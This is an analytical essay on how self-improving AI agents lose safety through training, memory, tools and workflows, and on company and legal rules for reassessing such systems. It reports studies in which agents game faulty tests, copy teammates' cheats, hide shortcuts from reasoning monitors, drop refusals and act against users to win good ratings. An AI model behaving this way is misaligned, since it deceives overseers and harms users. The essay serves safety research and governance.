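A penalty can make a model admit to fewer shortcuts without making it take fewer, which can mislead anyone who counts only admissions. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. If a penalty cuts the mentions to 10 and leaves the shortcuts unchanged, the unmentioned shortcuts rise from 10 to 30. An automated research agent that adjusts rewards could introduce such a penalty, and if its evaluator relied on the written reasoning, the loop would keep the change as an improvement.

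### Misevolution: one study, four routes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They looked for it in self-training, memory, tools and workflows.

To test self-training, Shao and colleagues compared models that other researchers had already trained with the models those had started from. They tested some models from Absolute Zero, in which a model learns from coding problems it sets itself, one from AgentGen, which generates planning tasks, and one from SEAgent, in which a model learns to operate a computer by practising what it got wrong. Safety fell in all of them. When Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, its safety declined gradually, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent's model stopped refusing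 harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites after training.

The memory test used SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent. It ran on a frozen Qwen model with 480 billion parameters and went through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, writing down strategies from its attempts to repair ordinary software. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests. With them in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted.

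This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the weights were identical and only the text given to the model changed. A further control that replaced the strategies with unrelated text of the same length would show whether their content caused the drop or whether any long insertion would have.

Memory also led agents to pursue good ratings instead of their users' interests. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, an agent received a new request along with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback, so the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, but never did so without the history.

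In a simulated service job, an agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds bring good ratings.

To test tools, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks in a row. For example, the first might be to unpack an archive, for which the agent could write and save a tool. The second might be to unpack an archive containing a file whose name would make the tool overwrite something outside the chosen folder. Across eight models and 25 such pairs, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a check before using it. Agents did even worse at vetting other people's code. When given 371 versions of popular software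 projects with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only 7.28% of them.

The last test used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model. AFlow improved a workflow on harmless coding problems for 20 rounds, and the winning design asked the model for three solutions and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Asking three times may explain the drop. If each attempt refuses independently with a probability of 36.3%, all three refuse only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), so a workflow that uses any solution over a refusal would lose most of its refusals even though the model had not changed. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The combining step also tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful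 one.

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training, and in the other cases they added an instruction, such as one saying that memories are "for reference only".

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
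| Memory (SE-Agent) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory (invented cases) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Downloaded code (best model) | Malicious projects refused | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |

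For memory and workflows, the instruction undid between a fifth and two-fifths of the damage. It helped far more with downloaded code, probably because the model could recognise much of the malicious code but had not checked for it.

### The 2026 repetition

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The two studies share several authors and much of their design, so the second is more a check on newer models than an independent replication.

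Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no unsafe action in any of the memory cases, with or without a history. The table gives the range for the other ten models.

| Field | Unsafe actions without memory | With memory | With memory and a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% | 0–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% | 70–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% | 30–80% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% | 0–60% |

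The test has only 40 cases across four fields, so one case changes a field's rate by about ten percentage points. The rise in customer service is still far too large to be chance. In sales, the models often acted unsafely with no memory at all, so memory accounts for only part of the final rate. The safety instruction had inconsistent effects. With it, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe actions fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales.

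In the tool tests, between 24% and 56% of the second tasks ended unsafely, and the models accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Liu and colleagues report that both rates were zero before self-improvement, but the scores count only harm from reusing a saved tool or adopting a downloaded project, so an agent that can do neither always scores zero. A safety instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects from 86% to 3% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95% to 3%, but barely changed the results for three other models. Newer models therefore do not reliably solve the problem, although some respond much better to a warning.

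In the same report, however, one agent's edits to its own instructions made models more resistant to attack. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that keeps its core instructions in a file it can edit, called SOUL. The researchers let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some of them rewrote the file. They then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tested each against 30 attacks with hidden instructions. On every model, between one and six fewer attacks succeeded than with the original file. The likely reason is that the agents had been reading about safety, which 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed. On a forum where posts praised risk-taking, the same process might have produced a worse file.

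### What a drop in safety can establish

These figures do not show which route is most dangerous, because SE-Agent and the AFlow workflow were tested on the same kind of harmful coding request but used different models. SE-Agent's model initially refused nearly 100% of requests, while AFlow's refused 36.3%. Refusals fell more in percentage points with memory (45 against 31), but proportionally more with workflow search (85% against 45%).

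A drop in safety after self-training does not show that self-improvement caused it. Training a model on almost anything can weaken its safety, and Gong and colleagues cite studies of ordinary fine-tuning, some of it on benign data, as a reason to test safety separately from capability. To isolate the effect of self-improvement, researchers could train a second copy of the starting model by the same method, for the same number of steps, on problems written by people. Suppose the starting model gives safe answers 70% of the time, the self-trained copy 60% and the second copy 61%. Self-generated problems would then account for one point of the loss and ordinary training for nine. This distinction doesn't affect whether a developer should retest, since the model is less safe either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy, because better self-generated problems would recover only one point.

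The memory cases have a different weakness because the researchers wrote the histories. These cases show that such a history would mislead most models, but not how often an agent would accumulate one in real work. SE-Agent and the refund agent did build their own memories, though the refund result comes from one simulation with ten test questions. The tests with malicious projects do not measure a change in the model. A model that fails to notice malicious code had that weakness before it started collecting tools, and self-improvement only creates more opportunities for the weakness to cause harm.

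Few of the experiments follow a system through many updates. Gong and colleagues treat it as an open question whether protections established at one checkpoint survive a long series of different changes. Absolute Zero's gradual decline over 200 steps is some evidence that losses accumulate, but all of those steps used one kind of training.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A fault can also spread when no system changes its weights or code, because agents read each other's work. Vaid studied this in November 2026 with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

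Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who were not given it.

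When the record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Agents probably treat acceptance as permission, since they copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Seeing a rejected cheat probably also contributes, because it shows agents how to pass a test that no honest code can pass.

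When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record had not labelled it. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, a protection that AIDE² already uses against reward hacking.

In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

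The evidence that the habit of cheating lasts is weaker. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Stored notes may pass on less of the habit than a full record of the work, which is mildly reassuring for systems that keep summaries but less so for archives like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which keep the code.

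Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although another team had found an earlier Claude model more willing than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats. Still, testing each agent in isolation would have missed most of the cheating by susceptible models. An assessment of agents that share a memory or code archive should include tests in which they can see one another's accepted work.

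### ReSI: the same kind of loop, aimed at safety

In most of these experiments, the loop or the reward favoured success at a task and nothing in it measured safety. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built a loop that selects for safety directly. Each round has four steps:

1. Three automated methods attack the current model, Mₜ, and the program keeps the attacks that draw harmful answers.
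2. Short trials combine these attacks with different training methods, to find promising recipes.
3. The best recipes go on to full training. A language model, GPT-4o, helps to propose recipes and adjusts them when they fall short.
4. A fixed gate decides which of the new models are acceptable, and the one with the largest gain in safety becomes Mₜ₊₁.

A new model M passes the gate if it meets three conditions:

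ASR(M) < ASR(Mₜ), BC(M) ≥ BC(M₀) − ε and IF(M) ≥ IF(M₀) − ε

ASR is the share of attacks that succeed on a validation set. BC is the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. IF measures how well the model follows instructions, and ε is a small tolerance. The last two conditions compare each new model with the original, M₀, rather than with the previous round's model, so that small losses can't add up. If each round could lose one point relative to the round before, ten rounds could lose ten points without failing the gate.

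The hardest test was X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and that the training had not used.

| Model | Accepted rounds | Successful attacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 100% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | 98.7% | 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% | 43.4% |

The average fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four frontier models compared, had a rate of 56.69%. Most other abilities changed little, but Ministral's score on difficult science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. The gate did not test scientific knowledge, so it could not prevent that loss.

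ReSI shows that a largely automated loop can make a model safer by the measure it selects for, and that the gain can extend to a kind of attack it did not train on. It is less clear how much repeating the loop contributed. On the Qwen model, MAGIC, an existing method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other, matched ReSI's 17.0% on X-Teaming. ReSI did better on another attack that its training had not used, which succeeded 4% of the time against its model and 32% against MAGIC's. The loop also stopped after one to three accepted rounds, when no further candidate passed the gate, so the experiment provides little evidence about long sequences of updates.

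The gate's safety condition covers harmful requests but not cheating on tests, bypassed permissions or misleading memories. ReSI's models have also not been tested against an attacker trained specifically to defeat them, the kind that broke KataGo's defences.

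## When a system must be reassessed: company frameworks and laws, 2023–2026

In the misevolution experiments, a stored memory or a new workflow made agents less safe while the model's weights stayed the same. Whether a developer would notice such a change in a released product depends partly on whether it has to test the product again. Companies began writing rules for retesting in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By December 2025, twelve companies had published similar frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The European Union and California have added their own rules.

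These documents rely on five kinds of trigger:

- **A new model.** The developer is about to release a model or use it widely inside the company.
- **A rise in training compute.** The model has had much more training, or performs as if it had.
- **A capability threshold.** Tests suggest that the model can do something the developer has defined in advance as dangerous.
- **A substantial modification.** A change to an existing system makes the old results doubtful.
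- **Elapsed time.** A fixed number of months has passed.

A capability threshold rarely starts an assessment by itself, because developers usually learn through testing that a model has crossed it. Something else, such as a release date, has to prompt the test, and the threshold then determines which safeguards must follow.

### Anthropic: from compute to the calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this standard if its results on risk-relevant tests improved by as much as they would with a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other enhancements, including better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. Anthropic counted the enhancements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their combined effect.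 The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the compute trigger. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that Anthropic has released, and some that it uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases:

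- It releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

The rewrite also weakened an older promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important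 decisions.

The rewrite has mixed effects for self-improving systems. A calendar-based rule is easier to follow than one based on a compute measure that Anthropic called an open research question. But the new rule no longer explicitly counts improvements to scaffolds.

### OpenAI: changes to a released system

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching ..." and poses risks that no existing safeguards report addresses. Examples include new frontier models, powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and "significant new features" that make an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". A change can therefore require an assessment even if the model's weights stay the same. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

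The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not cover an agent that cheats on tests or grants unreasonable refunds, unless that behaviour is a sign of a much larger danger.

This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI decided to do so after its Astra model neared the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The article also reports that new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

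OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. It introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before broader internal use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Such a rule would catch faults from self-training sooner, but a scaffold can change long after the run ends.

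### Google DeepMind, the European Union and California

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework took effect on 17 April 2026. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI reassess their systems largely after training events, such as the end of a post-training run or a jump in effective compute. This describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework better than version 3.4, and OpenAI's clause on new features is an exception.

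The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR's 2025 template for such frameworks). An earlier version of the template (also METR, 2025) lists self-improvement among the possible causes of loss of control.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI applies the code. OpenAI updates a model's report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". This could happen through further post-training, new uses or integrations that increase risk, or a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities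 have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies under the code as similarly safe or safer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

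### Thresholds for automated research

The companies also define levels at which AI's contribution to AI research calls for stronger safeguards.

| Framework | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| | AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated R&D | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress |
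| OpenAI, 2025 | High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| | Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
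| | Automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost |

Such levels are hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling the level out required more subjective assessments than it would like. The rewrite later that month replaced the level.

In the new definition, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective training compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. The new rate must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three model generations. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

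Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold is not met if AI merely compensates for a slowdown. For example, if progress would have halved because new ideas had become harder to find, AI that kept it at the old rate would have doubled the speed of research relative to what it would have been without AI. Anthropic would not count this doubling, because the actual rate of progress may stay constant. The exclusion makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration. It is less suitable for deciding how closely to check the research, since AI could be doing most of the research, including writing the tests, while overall progress stays steady.

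METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is close to this threshold, and METR's uncertainty range includes values on both sides of it. The same speedup would be well short of OpenAI's criterion, which requires a fivefold speedup sustained for several months. Two companies with equally automated research could therefore disagree about whether they had crossed a critical threshold.

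### How the triggers fit the methods

The next two tables compare the methods of self-improvement, starting with how each changes a system.

| Method | What changes | Can people read the change? | What judges it? | How fast do changes accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Design of a network not yet in use | Usually | Validation score | Many candidates before release, none after |
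| Self-play | Weights | No | Game rules, code interpreter or judge | Throughout training |
| Training on the model's own output | Weights | The data, but not the weights | Known answers, tests, a judge or the model itself | With every training round |
| Algorithm search | Code for building or running models | Yes | Tests, timings or proofs | One component at a time |
| Scaffold rewriting | Instructions, tools and control code | Yes, given enough time | Benchmark score | Up to several times a day |
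| Memory and skills | Notes and stored procedures | Yes | Usually the agent, sometimes a user or test | With every task |
| Weight updates after release | Weights | No | User reactions and automatic tests | As often as every five hours at Cursor |
| Automated research | Any part, usually leading to a new model | Partly | Experiments, models and people | With every project |

| Method | How to undo the change | Trigger most likely to catch it | Suitable test |
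|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Choose another design | New model | Full assessment of the finished model |
| Self-play | Restore an earlier checkpoint | New model | Attackers trained against the latest checkpoint |
| Training on the model's own output | Restore a checkpoint and discard data from affected models | New model | Outside tests on every checkpoint, including behaviour unrelated to the training |
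| Algorithm search | Replace the code and retrain affected models | New model, if the code affects training | Review or proof of the code, plus tests of models trained with it |
| Scaffold rewriting | Restore the old files | Substantial modification or elapsed time | Hidden safety tests on the whole agent |
| Memory and skills | Delete the entry and everything derived from it | Elapsed time | Comparison of a learning copy with a frozen one |
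| Weight updates after release | Restore an earlier checkpoint | New model, if the developer counts each update as one | Short tests on every checkpoint and regular full assessments |
| Automated research | Remove the faulty part and rebuild the model | New model or research threshold | Full assessment with tests that the models involved neither wrote nor saw |

The reassessment triggers work best for methods that produce a new model. They work least well for changes to scaffolds and memories, although people can read those changes more easily than changes to weights. Memory is especially hard to cover. Adding a memory feature may count as a modification, but an assessment at launch tests an empty memory. The notes that later change the agent's behaviour accumulate one at a time, and no single note is large enough to count as a modification.

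### A system assessed in January

Suppose a company releases a coding agent in January after a full assessment. In March the agent's scaffold is rewritten so that the agent can create and keep tools. In May the company adds a memory that lasts between sessions. The weights never change. The table shows whether each document would require a new assessment if it applied to this company.

| Document | New scaffold in March | Memory in May |
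|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes, in July | Yes, in July |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | In a Risk Report by July | In a Risk Report, possibly not until November |
| OpenAI, 2025 | If January's reports no longer apply | If January's reports no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Probably not, on Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' account | Probably not, on the same account |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | If the change materially increases risk | If the change materially increases risk |
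| California's SB 53 | Only if the company considers the model substantially modified | Only if the company considers the model substantially modified |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gives the clearest answer, because six months of improvements would have accumulated by July, whatever their effect. Under version 3.4, the answer depends on the dates of the reports and the changes. A Risk Report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose the company publishes one report on 15 January and another on 15 May, with a coverage date of 15 April for the second. The second report includes the new scaffold but can omit a memory launched on 1 May. The next report could come as late as 15 November, six and a half months after the launch.

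A Risk Report also need not include new tests of the agent. Anthropic must present evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, but the policy does not require that evidence to come from the current scaffold. The company could reuse January's results if it judged that they still applied.

OpenAI's wording fits the case best, since persistent memory and self-made tools are plausibly significant new features. But the framework requires action only if the change could plausibly take the system past a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. A memory that makes the agent more likely to bypass permissions might not meet that condition.

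OpenAI applies the EU code to changes in use and integration, so the code could cover both changes. If the company saw no increase in risk, its six-monthly check would come in July, when it could decide that no update was necessary. SB 53 refers to modified models, and here the model is the same. Apart from Anthropic's fixed dates, every answer in the table depends on the company's own judgement, and the company would have to make that judgement before running the tests that could inform it.

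### States, updates, trajectories and lines of descent

Gong and colleagues propose assessing a self-improving system at four levels:

- A **state** is the system as it exists at one moment, such as the coding agent in January.
- An **accepted update** is a change from one state to the next, such as the March rewrite. The assessor compares the agent before and after.
- A **trajectory** is a series of states over time. It can reveal effects that build up or appear late.
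- A **lineage**, or line of descent, includes the systems and materials that inherit something from the original, such as a model trained on the agent's sessions or another agent that copies its skills.

Most company assessments examine a system as it is at a particular time. This is enough for architecture search, which stops before release. With scaffold rewriting, algorithm search and frequent weight updates, accepted updates also need to be tested, because the developer has to know which change caused a problem to reverse that change. A new evaluator or improvement procedure also needs testing when it is accepted, even if its effects appear only in later updates.

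Systems that change through self-play, repeated self-training or memory must be tested for changes that accumulate over many updates. Suppose an agent starts with a harmful-action rate of 1%, and each of 20 updates adds 0.2 percentage points. If the developer tests each version on 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring versions is at least 0.4 points, so a single increase is almost impossible to detect. After 20 updates the rate is 5%, four points above the original version, and that difference is about five times its standard error. The developer therefore has to keep the original version and regularly compare new versions with it.

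Lines of descent matter most when one system produces material for others, as with models that write their successors' training data, archives of self-rewriting agents, shared training code and automated research. Gong and colleagues warn that finding the same fault in several descendants does not prove that they inherited it. For example, two agents might both bypass permissions because they use the same base model. To determine whether a fault was inherited, an assessor needs records of what each agent received, and could also test a comparable agent that received nothing from the suspected source.

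### Cost, false alarms and strong scaffolds

Testing every change in full would be too expensive for most of these methods, but a developer can use a quick test to decide which changes need a full assessment. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, ten of which seriously weaken safety. A quick test that catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag about 59. The company would then carry out about 59 full assessments instead of 1,000 and miss one harmful change, which a regular test of the whole trajectory might still catch.

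Companies already have the beginnings of a tiered assessment system. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a comprehensive one was necessary. OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed.

Even in this example, 50 of the 59 alarms are false. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the same problem if auditors monitor whether a scaffold is expanding what an agent can do. They argue that such growth is necessary for sustained gains but does not guarantee them, which means many growing scaffolds would level off anyway. A narrower trigger could respond only when an agent keeps a new tool, gains a permission or changes one of its own checks. It would ignore most edits to instructions but might miss one that weakens a safeguard.

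Another objection is that developers already test their models with strong scaffolds. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and with versions of the model that rarely refuse. If the scaffold used for testing in January was better than the one introduced in March, the January results may already cover anything the new agent can do. That possibility is a good reason not to repeat every capability test after every edit.

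The best scaffold for a model in January may not be the best in May. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound and says it reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve. A frozen model may eventually limit what scaffolds can achieve, but nobody knows how far that limit is above the January results.

Capability tests estimate the most a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, but they do not show whether a particular agent, with its current memory and tools, still refuses harmful requests and respects permissions. A test on a model whose refusals have been removed would not detect the fall in refusals among agents with memories.

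The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It aims to develop thresholds and procedures for escalation.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone with access to a released product can run the same tests every month and look for changes. If refusals fall, the tester knows something has changed but usually cannot tell whether the cause is the weights, the scaffold, a memory or a different model behind the same name. If the scaffold is open, outsiders can also read its code. They cannot test models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones most likely to be doing its research.

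Outsiders depend largely on what companies publish about the improvement loop itself. Chen and colleagues say the least-researched area is how to measure self-improvement well enough for governance. A published score shows how well the winning version performed. To check the loop, an outsider would also need to know how many candidates the company rejected, which evaluator it used, whether the evaluator changed, and which updates a person approved.

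Company policies give outside reviewers some access. OpenAI arranges outside testing when it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report that covers a model above the automated-research threshold if the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see all or part of a nearly unredacted report and publish their findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review.

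Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a wrong decision could mean that no outside check is required. About once a year, the company also has a third party check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

Logs may provide the most useful evidence. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and search the records with AI for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles. It intends to report its progress and notable findings in Risk Reports. Such logs could show which system proposed a change, what evaluated it and who approved it. Anthropic itself warns in its recommendations that highly capable systems might manipulate the evidence used to assess them, so outsiders would still need enough of the original records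 to check the AI's summary.
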